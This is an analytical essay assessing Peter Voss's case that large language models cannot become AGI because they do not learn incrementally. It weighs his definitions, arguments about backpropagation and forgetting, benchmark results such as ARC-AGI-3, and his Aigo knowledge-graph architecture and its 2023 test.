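# Peter Voss's case against deep learning and large language models as paths to AGI

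## Who Peter Voss is and what he means by AGI

Peter Voss is an entrepreneur and AI researcher who has spent about twenty-five years trying to build a machine that learns and reasons the way people do. He belonged to the small group that adopted the name "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for this goal in the early 2000s. He has long criticized the now-dominant method of training very large neural networks on very large amounts of data. His central objection is that such a network stops learning when its training ends, and that a system that cannot keep learning cannot be generally intelligent, however much knowledge it contains. He now applies this argument to large language models (LLMs), the networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and promotes an alternative he calls cognitive AI.

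### From business software to AI

Voss moved from Germany to South Africa at twelve, worked his way up from electrician to electronics engineer, and then, in his words, fell in love with software. He built a company around a package that medium-sized businesses used to run their accounts, purchasing and operations. According to Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss on AI*, it grew to several hundred employees within seven years and listed on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, and Voss sold his interest in 1993. The biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss* page dates the listing to 1987, the sale to 1992 and his move to the United States to 1995.

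Voss became interested in AI because he was frustrated with his own software product. He told the podcast of the consultancy Earley Information Science that software is "inherently quite dumb" because it crashed or did something nonsensical when the programmer had not anticipated a situation. He spent five years studying intelligence, reading about theory of knowledge, child development, animal cognition and IQ tests. Two conclusions from that period recur throughout his later writing. The first is that humans differ from chimpanzees in their ability to form abstract concepts and build further concepts on them. He uses this to explain why young chimpanzees start out ahead of human infants but then stop progressing, even when a human family raises them. The second is that metacognition, a mind's ability to monitor and direct its own thinking, is important. While developing a test of cognitive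 strengths and weaknesses in South Africa, he came to believe that picking the right mental strategy for a problem predicts general intelligence better than any other single trait.

In 2001 (2002 according to the Lifeboat biography), he founded Adaptive A.I. Inc., or a2i2, to turn these ideas into prototypes. Smart Action followed in 2008, selling call centres an automated telephone service built on the a2i2 engine. Voss ran it until 2013, then started AGI Innovations to develop the next version of the engine, and in 2017 founded Aigo.ai. In a podcast interview with Intel in March 2024, he described Aigo as two businesses, one working towards human-level AI and the other selling what he calls a "chatbot with a brain" to companies such as 1-800-Flowers. The customer-service work has influenced his standards, which include that a system talking to a retailer's customers must satisfy the legal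 department and should remember what each customer said last time.

### Who named AGI

Voss and Jovanović (2023) recount in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* that by 2001 several researchers had independently concluded that it was time to return to AI's original aim, a thinking machine. They agreed to write a book together, and in 2002, by their account, three of the contributors, Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Voss, coined "artificial general intelligence" for its title. According to the blog post *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019), which summarises an earlier account by Voss, the group found only about a dozen other people doing this kind of research.

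Goertzel remembers it differently. He and Cassio Pennachin were editing the book under the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. In his 2011 post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he credits Legg with the suggestion they used and does not mention Voss. The two accounts may describe the same emails, with one man remembering who proposed the phrase and the other remembering who settled on it. Both men date it to 2002, so the 2001 date in some biographies of Voss looks like a mistake. They also agree that "general" means broad and evokes the *g* factor, psychologists' term for the general ability that IQ tests try to measure.

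None of the three was the first to use the phrase. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had written of "advanced artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races. Goertzel learned of this some years after the book and acknowledges it. "Coined" is therefore too strong, though the book's circle spread the term and seems to have arrived at it independently. Gubrud's definition differs in emphasis from the one Voss would adopt. Gubrud required that the systems be able to acquire general knowledge, but he wrote that what mattered was that they could replace human brains in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle.

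### Voss's definition

Voss's *LLMs are not the Path to AGI* defines AGI as a computer system that learns "incrementally, in real time, by itself", and so becomes able to do reliably any cognitive task that a competent human can, including finding new knowledge and solving unfamiliar problems. Voss says this matches what the group had in mind in 2002.

"Incrementally" means that the system adds one item at a time to what it already has, without going back over everything else. Voss's example is a person reading a technical paper, who takes in a sentence, asks whether it is new or contradicts something familiar, perhaps looks something up or asks a teacher, and only then goes on. "In real time" means that the system learns while it is working. A child who sees one picture of a giraffe can recognise the next giraffe, and Voss expects the same of a machine.

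A system that learns "by itself" does so without a team of engineers preparing the data and deciding what it will learn next, but it can still have teachers. Voss and Jovanović list instruction among the proper ways to learn, along with imitation, exploration, and trial and error, and in one place they say only "(semi-)autonomous". Voss usually describes a system that takes up a new profession by "hitting the books".

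Reliability is part of the definition because most work has many steps. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it has about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of completing eight steps without a mistake.

"Cognitive" limits the claim to work that a person could do at a desk. Voss calls this the Helen Hawking theory of AGI, after Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, and Stephen Hawking, who could barely move. Both were intelligent, so a machine can be too without sharp senses or nimble hands. It has to match a competent person, not a genius, but the bar is still high because it must do so in every such job, including research.

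Voss and Jovanović also give a longer list of abilities they think this requires, including forming concepts and analogies without help, unlearning what turns out to be wrong, reasoning about what other people think, and having both short-term and long-term memory.

The definition does not specify where a system must store what it learns. A system that kept what it learned in a notebook or a database, and used it as well as a person uses memory, would seem to satisfy it. Voss holds that no such arrangement will be good enough and that the core of the system has to change. This is a separate engineering claim that needs its own evidence.

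### How other definitions differ

Most definitions of AGI describe what a system can do and leave open how it came to do it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale that grades systems from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". They deliberately based it on what an AI demonstrably does, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

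Voss judges whether a machine is AGI by its ability to learn, rather than by what it already knows or can do. Suppose one machine does every desk job as well as a professional from the day of its release, but takes up a new field only when its makers ship a new version. Another has the knowledge of a small child but can learn any profession by studying it. A performance scale would rate the first as AGI and give the second a very low score. Voss would not consider the first AGI at all, because it lacks the second machine's ability to learn new fields by itself. He already held this view in a 2005 lecture, published as Voss (2006), where he remarked that dictionaries contain a great deal of knowledge but are not intelligent.

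Like Voss, François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzle tests, treats intelligence as the ability to generalise and acquire new skills. According to Bennett's (2025) summary of Chollet's account, an AGI does this at least as well as a human. *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, also treats as central the ability to acquire skills efficiently, without retraining for each task. Voss goes further than either by requiring new skills to become a lasting part of the system.

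How people interpret the same results now depends on their definition of AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him personally "I do think we're there". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which is attached to the research conference on AGI, points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Under a definition based on performance, there was considerable evidence for their claims, including Astra's score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, a test of skill acquisition in which a system has to work out the goal and rules of an unfamiliar environment without instructions. It scored 62.7% in the standard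 set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. These scores show learning on the spot, which is strong evidence under a definition like Chollet's, but they do not settle the matter under Voss's, because a system can score well without retaining anything it learned after the test ends.

Voss's definition of AGI makes a project like his harder to evaluate. He and Jovanović argue that early AGI systems will do very badly on existing benchmarks. That may be true, but it means a poor score cannot count against such a project, so the project needs some other test that it could fail.

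### External and internal intelligence

Voss's preference for learning over knowledge also underlies his distinction between external and internal intelligence. His standard example of external intelligence is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not play checkers. Its engineers had worked out how a computer might play good chess, so Voss attributes the intelligence to them. A system with internal intelligence would work out for itself how to solve a new problem. Voss and Jovanović think AI research moves towards external intelligence almost by default, because a team under pressure to show results will get them sooner by adding its own ingenuity than by building a system that can do without it. They call this "the Narrow AI trap".

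The point is persuasive for Deep Blue but weaker for neural networks, to which Voss also applies it. He says that people solved the problem of predicting how proteins fold by preparing the data and designing the network. They did both, but nobody wrote down the rules that turn a protein's sequence into a shape, the way Deep Blue's engineers wrote down what makes a good chess position. Training produced those rules from examples. The distinction is even harder to maintain for an LLM, since its developers did not work out a method for each of the thousands of tasks it can perform, and Voss himself grants that ChatGPT has a much broader range than earlier systems.

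The remaining difference between the two kinds is who starts the learning. Voss and Jovanović contrast "externally initiated improvements" with improvement through the system's own experience. An LLM's improvements are external in this respect, because its developer decides when it trains and on what.

### The three waves

Voss places this distinction in a history of AI that he takes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Arati Prabhakar, then its director, described three waves in her slides *Powerful But Limited*: handcrafted knowledge, statistical learning and contextual adaptation. First-wave systems follow rules written by experts. Highnam (2019), testifying for DARPA to a Senate committee, gave the example of tax-preparation software. Second-wave systems find statistical patterns in large amounts of data. DARPA (2018) dates their beginnings to the 1990s, but Voss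 says they hit the field "like a tsunami" around 2012. He puts LLMs in this wave.

Voss and DARPA differ over the third wave more than he acknowledges. In 2018 DARPA announced a two-billion-dollar campaign for it and described the aim as machines that reason about context and so make better partners for people. Voss and Jovanović's own interpretation is that the third wave "fully aligns with the requirements of AGI", and they name cognitive architectures, designs that specify the parts of a mind and how they work together, as an obvious candidate. Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reproduces the text of DARPA's talk, which predates the first GPT model and opens by distancing the agency from discussion of machines that overtake humanity. DARPA's scheme of waves is a convenient way to sort kinds of AI, but it isn't evidence of what LLMs can or cannot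 become.

### How a language model learns, and when it stops

Whether Voss is right about LLMs depends on how they work. An LLM is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Text goes in as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The calculation combines the tokens with the weights, layer after layer, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

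Training improves them by repetition. Take the words "the cat sat on the", where the text continues with "mat", and suppose the model gives "mat" a probability of 2%. A formula turns this into an error score, usually the negative logarithm of the probability, here about 3.9. At a probability of 50% the score would be about 0.7, and at certainty it would be zero. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and finds, for each weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger. Every weight moves a tiny step in the direction that lowers the error:

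new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

In practice, the computer averages these corrections over a large batch of passages before it takes the step, then goes on to the next batch. Defense Media Network describes the same procedure for a network that learns to tell cats from dogs in labelled photos, and notes that, surprisingly, the finished network also recognises animals in photos it has never processed. What the model has learned, including the fact about the cat, is spread across all its weights, which is one reason why it is difficult to change one fact without disturbing others.

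GPT stands for "generative pretrained transformer", a transformer being the type of network. According to Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023), the first GPT learned from about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance and fantasy, and OpenAI then refined it on questions and answers from Quora. Its successors train on trillions of words. Developers then train them further on examples of good answers and by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. These later stages also adjust the weights by backpropagation.

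After the developer releases the model, ordinary use doesn't change its weights, so Voss calls it "read-only". When someone types a question, the model computes a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

The text in the model's context window does change. The window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, including the user's question, the conversation so far, any documents the user has supplied, and the model's own output. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, the model can usually play it a few lines later. Researchers call this in-context learning. But the model can use the rules only while they are in the window. A new conversation starts without them unless the surrounding software has saved them and puts them back.

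Retrieval is a way of choosing what to put in the context window. A shop might keep its returns policy in a database outside the model. When a customer asks about a refund, a search program finds the relevant paragraph and inserts it into the context window along with the question, and the model answers from both. If the shop changes its policy, it edits the database, and the next answer reflects the change without any training. Changing the model itself requires either limited training on new material, known as fine-tuning, or training a whole new version. Voss has put the cost of training a leading model at more than $100 million in one place and at $400 million or more in another, and either is too much to spend on updating a returns policy.

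## The argument that language models cannot become AGI, and how it has held up

Voss's objection to batch training is older than language models. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) contrasted his design with mainstream AI on twelve points, including real-time interaction versus batch processing. He complained that many AI systems did all their learning in one go and could not adapt afterwards unless someone reprogrammed or retrained them. In a footnote, he called backpropagation one of the most powerful training algorithms but "not particularly amenable to incremental learning".

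Voss has made the claim much stronger since 2023, when he and Jovanović thought it "extremely unlikely" that LLMs would grow into AGI with relatively minor enhancements. In Boom Room's *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, an interview that seems to date from spring 2026, he says it is "impossible" for models that rely on backpropagation and reinforcement learning to learn incrementally.

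Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An AGI has to learn while it works, one item at a time, and keep what it learns.
2. An LLM's knowledge is in its weights, which do not change while people use it.
3. Nobody can update those weights one item at a time, because backpropagation needs large batches of data and because training on new material damages old abilities.
4. Supplying new information as text, through the context window or retrieval, does not make up for this.
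5. So an LLM cannot become an AGI, however large it grows.

Voss also argues that LLMs are unreliable because they generate answers from probabilities, that their concepts are not grounded in the world, and that they lack metacognition. These objections would count against LLMs even if the argument about learning failed.

The opening premise follows from Voss's definition of AGI, and he is right that ordinary use does not change a model's weights. The rest of his argument is open to dispute.

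### Batches and forgetting

Voss writes that the transformer relies on a form of backpropagation "which inherently requires batch training". This conflates an architecture with a training method. A transformer is an arrangement of calculations in which each token draws on information from the tokens before it. Backpropagation is a way to train networks, and engineers also use it on many other kinds of network. It does not require batches. It works on a single sentence, and a developer could run it after every message a user types. Developers average the corrections from many passages because the result is less erratic and because their chips can process many passages in parallel.

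This could damage what the model has already learned. A toy network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how. It receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and outputs *ax* + *by*. Both weights are 1, so it correctly outputs 2 for inputs of (1, 1). It is then trained on one new item, that inputs of (1, 0) should give 3. Only *a* affects that output, so training raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 1. The network now gets the new item right, but it outputs 4 for (1, 1). Weights of *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would fit both items, and training on the two together would have found them. The network lost the old item because the new training did nothing to preserve it.

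A large network has the same problem across billions of weights. To a close approximation, one small step of training on new material has this effect on old material:

change in old error ≈ −step size × sum over all weights of (slope of old error × slope of new error)

The slope is how much an error rises per unit increase in a weight. If the old and new material mostly require the same adjustments, learning one improves performance on the other. If they require opposite adjustments, learning the new material worsens performance on the old, and many such steps in a row can wipe out an ability. This effect, called catastrophic forgetting, supports Voss's third premise much better than the need for batches does.

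His evidence that the problem has no solution is weaker. In the Boom Room interview, he cites a review he co-authored of more than 200 papers on getting LLMs to learn incrementally, and sums up the result as "it can't be done basically". *Towards Lifelong Learning of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the same field, lists a review by Jovanović and Voss titled *Trends and Challenges of Real-time Learning in Large Language Models*. If this is the review he means, it is about two years older than the interview. Even a complete survey of failed attempts would not show that success is impossible.

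Researchers developed several ways to reduce forgetting before LLMs existed. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (2025), a roadmap for agents that keep learning, cites a number of them. iCaRL, a 2017 method for image recognition, keeps a few examples of each category learned and mixes them into later training. In the toy network, this would mean keeping (1, 1) in the mix, which is enough to bring *b* to −1. Other methods generate substitutes for the old examples. Variational continual learning, from 2018, resists changes to a weight more strongly the more precisely earlier training had determined its value. All of these methods still use backpropagation, and they reduce forgetting without eliminating it. Rehearsing old examples also partly conflicts with Voss's requirement that a system add an item without revisiting the rest, to an extent that depends on how much the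 system has to rehearse.

Voss now includes reinforcement learning among the obstacles, which is odd because he wrote in 2002 that his own prototype adjusted its links between stimulus and response "through ongoing reinforcement learning". He presumably means the version that LLM developers use, in which rewards drive backpropagation through the whole network. If so, his objection is again about forgetting.

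He also says that the heads of the big laboratories, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, have acknowledged that AGI needs real-time learning. He adds that their funding depends on "not connecting the dots". If they did acknowledge it, that is good evidence that current LLMs lack something important, but little evidence about whether LLMs can acquire it.

### Learning without changing the weights

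Voss objects to proposals for longer context windows or retrieval. He argues that a model cannot reliably find or use what is in its window because the information there lacks proper structure, and that long contexts are slow and expensive. He adds that the search step in retrieval makes statistical errors of its own, and that neither technique updates the core model "in a systematic or permanent manner".

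ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of whether a model can use what is in its context window. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the player of each small game receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, and has to discover what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took on their first try, so a system that wins with many unnecessary actions scores badly. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. When the test launched in March 2026, the best verified score by a leading model was 0.51%, and by July it was 7.78%.

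GPT-6 Astra's two September scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the other preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The model's training was the same in both. OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, as it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, an eightfold rise in about two months.

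Later models show a similar gap. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model cannot make reliable use of its context. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. The gap between the two columns partly supports Voss, because it shows how much worse a model can do when only its own written notes carry over from one step to the next. The evidence on cost is against him, at least for tasks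 of this size, because the second harness used 49% fewer tokens on games that Astra solved both ways.

The results also complicate Voss's favourite comparison with children, who learn language from a few million words. LLMs need vastly more data than a child at first, but once trained, Astra learned unfamiliar games from less experience than most adults needed. Voss's comparison of the brain's 20 watts with "20 gigawatts" is less fair, because it sets one person against data centres that serve a large part of the world, and 20 gigawatts shared among a billion users is 20 watts each.

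None of this shows whether the learning lasts, because playing a game does not change Astra's weights. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which is one reason ARC Prize gives for not calling Astra an AGI.

Software can save a model's notes permanently, but it is less clear what kinds of knowledge notes can hold. A shop's returns policy fits in a paragraph that a search can easily find. An experienced customer service agent's sense of which complaints are about to escalate is harder to write down, and it is not obvious what search would retrieve it at the right moment. If a growing file of notes can hold that kind of skill, Voss's fourth premise is false and his argument fails. Otherwise, he has identified a real limit, though better methods of updating weights might still remove it.

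### Whether an LLM's concepts mean anything

Voss's grounding objection also goes back to 2002. He held that a system gets the meaning of its concepts from perceiving and acting, and that it cannot connect its knowledge to reality if it forms them any other way. He listed attempts to get "meaningful conversation from an isolated network of symbols" among the field's costly disappointments. A model trained only on text closely fits that description, and such models now hold conversations that people find meaningful enough to pay for. Voss concedes in the interview that "really nobody expected" this level of performance from scaling.

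*Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) gives a more technical version of the argument. An LLM represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar surroundings. Voss and Jovanović object that these vectors reflect which words occur together, or what helps prediction, instead of features of real things. They add that every vector has the same length, whatever the concept, and that the vectors do not change while the model is in use.

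The last point is only half right. The vector that a model looks up for "bank" at the start is fixed, but each layer then revises it using the surrounding text, so by the later layers "bank" has one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". The model does this afresh for every passage and does not keep the revisions. The fixed length is also less restrictive than it sounds, since a vector with thousands of entries can represent a great many features in different combinations.

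A deeper question is whether prediction can yield knowledge of real things. This is hard to answer, partly because it is hard to say what an ungrounded system should be unable to do. Voss proposed a specific test in his 2002 essay, called Maze Explorer, in which a system moves about a virtual world, discovers which objects help or hinder it, and learns to reach hidden rewards. He wrote that the tasks themselves were not new, but that doing them without any task-specific programming would be significant.

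ARC-AGI-3 is a fair approximation of that test. One of its games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, the model wrote a program for navigating the maze, then others for combat and for the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. In other games it invented a compact notation for objects, positions and rules. This looks a lot like forming concepts through interaction. A defender of Voss could reply that Astra started with an enormous amount of human knowledge, whereas his system was supposed to start with very little. That is true, but the origin of the ability gives no reason to think that the resulting concepts are empty.

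### How errors add up

Voss takes "generative" to mean that LLMs "make up stuff" from training data of mixed quality. He argues that this makes them unfit for long tasks, because a model that is 95% reliable at each step has a 66% chance of completing eight steps.

The arithmetic is correct if errors are independent and go uncorrected. If the system instead checks each step and repairs nine errors out of ten, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of completing all eight steps rises to 0.995⁸, or about 96%. The effect is larger on longer tasks. The chance of success drops to half after about 14 steps at 95% reliability per step, and after about 138 steps at 99.5%. Small gains in reliability can therefore greatly extend the length of task an agent can finish. The evaluator METR uses this task length as a measure of progress.

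Whether the model's errors are independent also matters, and correlated errors can help or hurt. If the errors all come from misreading the customer's request in one conversation out of twenty, the model will still get through 95% of conversations without a mistake. But having the same model check its work is then much less likely to help, because it may misread the request again. Voss makes a similar point when he says that having one LLM monitor another is of limited use if neither can detect its own errors.

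Mathematics is the extreme case, since a single wrong step can invalidate a proof. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. An internal OpenAI model had generated the proof, which according to Faisal deals with the forced equations, where an outside force acts on the fluid. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise the proof, which means writing it so that software can check every step, and to verify it. If each step had a 95% chance of being right and no errors were corrected, a thousand-step argument would have essentially no chance of being sound. Checking makes such arguments possible even when the system proposing the steps is fallible.

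Voss complains that with enough safeguards around an LLM "the tail is wagging the dog", and he questions how much the LLM is contributing. Here the LLM clearly supplies the steps of the proof, since a proof checker can only reject bad ones. If the proof is correct, it is also strong evidence against Voss and Jovanović's claim that LLMs "fundamentally lack robust reasoning", and it meets one clause of Voss's definition, the discovery of new knowledge. It does not meet the clause about learning, since producing a proof does not by itself change the model's weights.

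Voss describes a different experience in the Boom Room interview. He says AI coding tools have raised his team's productivity by perhaps 10%, because they excel at code that people have written many times before and fail on the unusual code his company needs. Given the mathematics, a more likely explanation than novelty alone is that his engineers have no quick and complete test of whether a new piece of cognitive architecture is right.

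Most office work resembles Voss's case more than the mathematician's. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. An employee who failed that often would lose the job. But the kind of failure may be changing. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and judged in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its remaining weaknesses were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one user's impression, but if it is right, Voss's explanation of why LLMs fail applies to fewer and fewer of their actual failures.

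### Metacognition and real work

Voss uses the example of a new call-centre employee to show what LLMs lack. The employee reads the manuals, listens to some calls and begins work, and knows when to look something up or fetch a supervisor. Voss thinks LLMs cannot do this because they do not monitor their own thinking. For Voss and Jovanović, this monitoring includes what they call cognitive emotions, signals such as surprise, confusion and certainty that indicate when to slow down.

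Astra habitually compares its predictions with what happened in a game. A mismatch serves part of the function of surprise by showing the model that its picture of the game is wrong. But much professional work lacks the immediate correction that a game provides, so the worker has to judge whether a draft is good enough.

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on work of this kind. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave them tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, scoring 17 points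 more than GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

The models' failures fit Voss's objection better than their scores do. On research tasks, they tended to settle for their first attempt, struggled to identify the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. A system that cannot tell that someone else's draft is better than its own has poor metacognition in Voss's sense. Still, Fable 5.2's lead over a model with similar benchmark scores suggests that this kind of judgement varies considerably among LLMs, which would be surprising if LLMs were inherently incapable of it.

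Epoch's results are less clear evidence about learning, because Epoch's employees have had months of feedback from colleagues and the models had not. The models might improve with the same feedback and a way to retain it, as Voss's account implies, or they might keep making the same misjudgements. Epoch would have to correct a model's work over several weeks to see whether it improved as a new employee would.

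## The cognitive architecture Voss proposes and the tests published for it

Voss's alternative is to store each correction as soon as it arrives, in a structure where changing one item leaves the rest unchanged. The basic idea has stayed much the same since 2002. His company built an early version, removed parts of it to make a commercial product, and is now trying to put them back.

### The 2002 prototype

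Voss aimed his first prototype at roughly animal-level ability because he believed that abstract thought, language and logic build on the same basic functions. It operated in a simulated two-dimensional world. Adjustable sensors, which he called probes, selected part of a scene and turned it into a feature vector, a list of measurements such as size, colour and speed.

The system then compared this vector with the patterns it had already stored. Each stored pattern had a tolerance, a margin within which a new vector counted as the same thing. A vector outside every margin became a new pattern. A vector inside one merged with the stored pattern through a mechanism Voss called "nudging". He kept the algorithm secret, but Growing Neural Gas, the self-organizing network that inspired his, uses this rule:

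new stored value = old stored value + rate × (observed value − old stored value)

Suppose the stored size of a ball is 10 and the learning rate is 0.1. When the system processes a ball of size 12, it changes the stored size to 10.2 and leaves the patterns for tables and dogs unchanged. Backpropagation can damage old knowledge because it changes weights that serve many purposes, whereas this architecture stores each pattern separately.

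Links joined patterns that occurred close together in time or space. When one pattern became active, it partly activated the patterns linked to it and made them easier to recognise, so a leash would make the system more likely to interpret a blurred shape as a dog. The patterns active at any moment also formed the system's short-term memory. Another probe monitored the system itself and adjusted settings such as its tolerance for noise and how much it explored, an early form of metacognition.

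Voss gave no scores, but he reported that the system ran on a single PC with 512 megabytes of memory, processing several complex patterns per second against more than a million stored features. He also planned tests in simulated worlds. In one, the system would monitor a factory, learn its normal appearance by scanning it, learn minor disturbances from a few examples, and raise the alarm at anything else.

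The difficult part of such a design is generalisation. Storing individual items is easy, but the system also has to work out which differences between them matter. If its tolerances are too wide, it merges dogs with cats, and if they are too narrow, it treats every dog as a new kind of thing. Adjusting tolerances on size and colour also cannot produce an abstract concept such as a refund. Voss called the ability to form concepts without help one of the key tests of intelligence, but he listed "abstract and merged concept formation" as future work.

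### How the knowledge graph handles a new fact

By 2023 the store of patterns had become a knowledge graph. Voss and Jovanović represent each concept as a vector with labeled entries. The entries for a dog can therefore differ in kind and number from those for a debt, and the system can add more as it learns. Links connect Rover, an individual dog, to the concept "dog", and "dog" to "animal". The whole graph sits in the computer's main memory. The graph serves as long-term memory, and its active part serves as short-term memory. Learning and reasoning work directly on the graph instead of passing information between separate modules.

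One of their test examples runs "Tina wants a dog and a cat. Actually, Tina only wants a cat". They do not publish a trace of how their system, Aigo, processes it, but their description implies roughly these steps:

1. Aigo identifies Tina as a person, and "dog" and "cat" as concepts it already has. It creates a node for Tina and adds two "wants" links, one to a dog and one to a cat.
2. Tina's node stays active, so Aigo connects the next sentence with the same person.
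3. Aigo interprets "only wants a cat" as ruling out other pets. This contradicts the link to a dog, and "actually" indicates that the newer statement is a correction.
4. Aigo deletes the link to a dog or marks it as out of date. If someone then asks what Tina wants, it follows the remaining link and answers "a cat".

The correction takes effect at once, lasts, and doesn't change anything else Aigo has stored about dogs. This is a clear example of what Voss means by incremental learning. But the graph makes only the last step easy. In step 3, the system has to infer that "only" rules out a dog but not lunch or a pay rise. An LLM learns this from huge amounts of text. Aigo has to learn it some other way, or its engineers have to write a rule for it.

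Voss told Earley Information Science that the graph must be able to hold contradictions, perhaps because newer statements are not always right. He told the Data Engineering Podcast that the system can also tag each item with its source, its date and the source's reliability. This is an advantage over an LLM, whose weights contain no such record, because someone who finds a wrong answer could trace and remove the statement that caused it.

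### The speed comparison

Voss and Jovanović argue that a separate database would be too slow, because every act of recognition or reasoning consults the graph. They timed searches for a node in Aigo's graph and in Neo4j, a widely used graph database. A million searches took 446 milliseconds in Aigo and 747,017 milliseconds in Neo4j, about 1,670 times as long. If understanding a sentence required 10,000 searches, they would take about 4.5 milliseconds in Aigo and about 7.5 seconds in Neo4j.

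Finding a node quickly, however, doesn't show that its contents are true or that the system could have learned the concept itself. An ordinary lookup table in a program's own memory also takes well under a microsecond per search, without learning anything. Neo4j probably spent much of its time on passing each request to a separate program, though Voss and Jovanović provide the details of the experiment only on request. Voss told the podcast that his graph was a thousand times faster than any available graph database, but the published comparison covers only Neo4j.

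### The August 2023 test

The main published evidence that Aigo learns is a test the company ran in August 2023. The company gave 419 simple statements to Aigo, GPT-4 and Claude 2, then asked each 737 questions. Aigo started with a few thousand general concepts, such as person, animal, red and small. It scored 88.89%, compared with 35.33% for Claude 2 and less than 1% for GPT-4.

GPT-4's result is nearly worthless as a comparison. The version tested had a context window of 8,000 tokens. The statements, at about 12 tokens each, would fill 5,000 of those, and the 737 questions and answers, at about 25 tokens a pair, would add 18,000. In one continuous conversation, the statements would have dropped out of the window long before the end. A score below 1% means at most seven correct answers, and Voss and Jovanović themselves write that GPT-4 "was unable to perform the test".

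Claude 2's result is more informative because the whole exchange fit in its 100,000-token window. It still answered only about a third of the questions correctly, which supports Voss's complaint that LLMs cannot reliably use what is in their context, at least as of 2023. Both models have long been superseded, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. In *Cognitive AI vs Statistical AI*, Voss acknowledges that windows can now hold hundreds of thousands of words, but maintains that models easily confuse which parts are relevant. Repeating the 2023 test with a current model would be an easy way to check this.

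Voss and Jovanović counted an answer as correct if it was on topic, grammatical and right "based on the correct source of information". That should give a whole number of correct answers out of 737, but neither published percentage matches one. For Aigo, 655 correct answers would be 88.87% and 656 would be 89.01%. For Claude 2, 260 would be 35.28% and 261 would be 35.41%. Half marks don't produce the published figures either, so the published rule is incomplete. The company may have given finer partial credit or excluded some questions. The discrepancy is too small to affect the ranking.

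A bigger concern is that the company designed the test, entered its own system and graded the answers. The grading rule leaves room for judgement, such as whether an LLM that gave the right answer had used the "correct source". An outside grader who did not know which system produced each answer would have made the result much more convincing.

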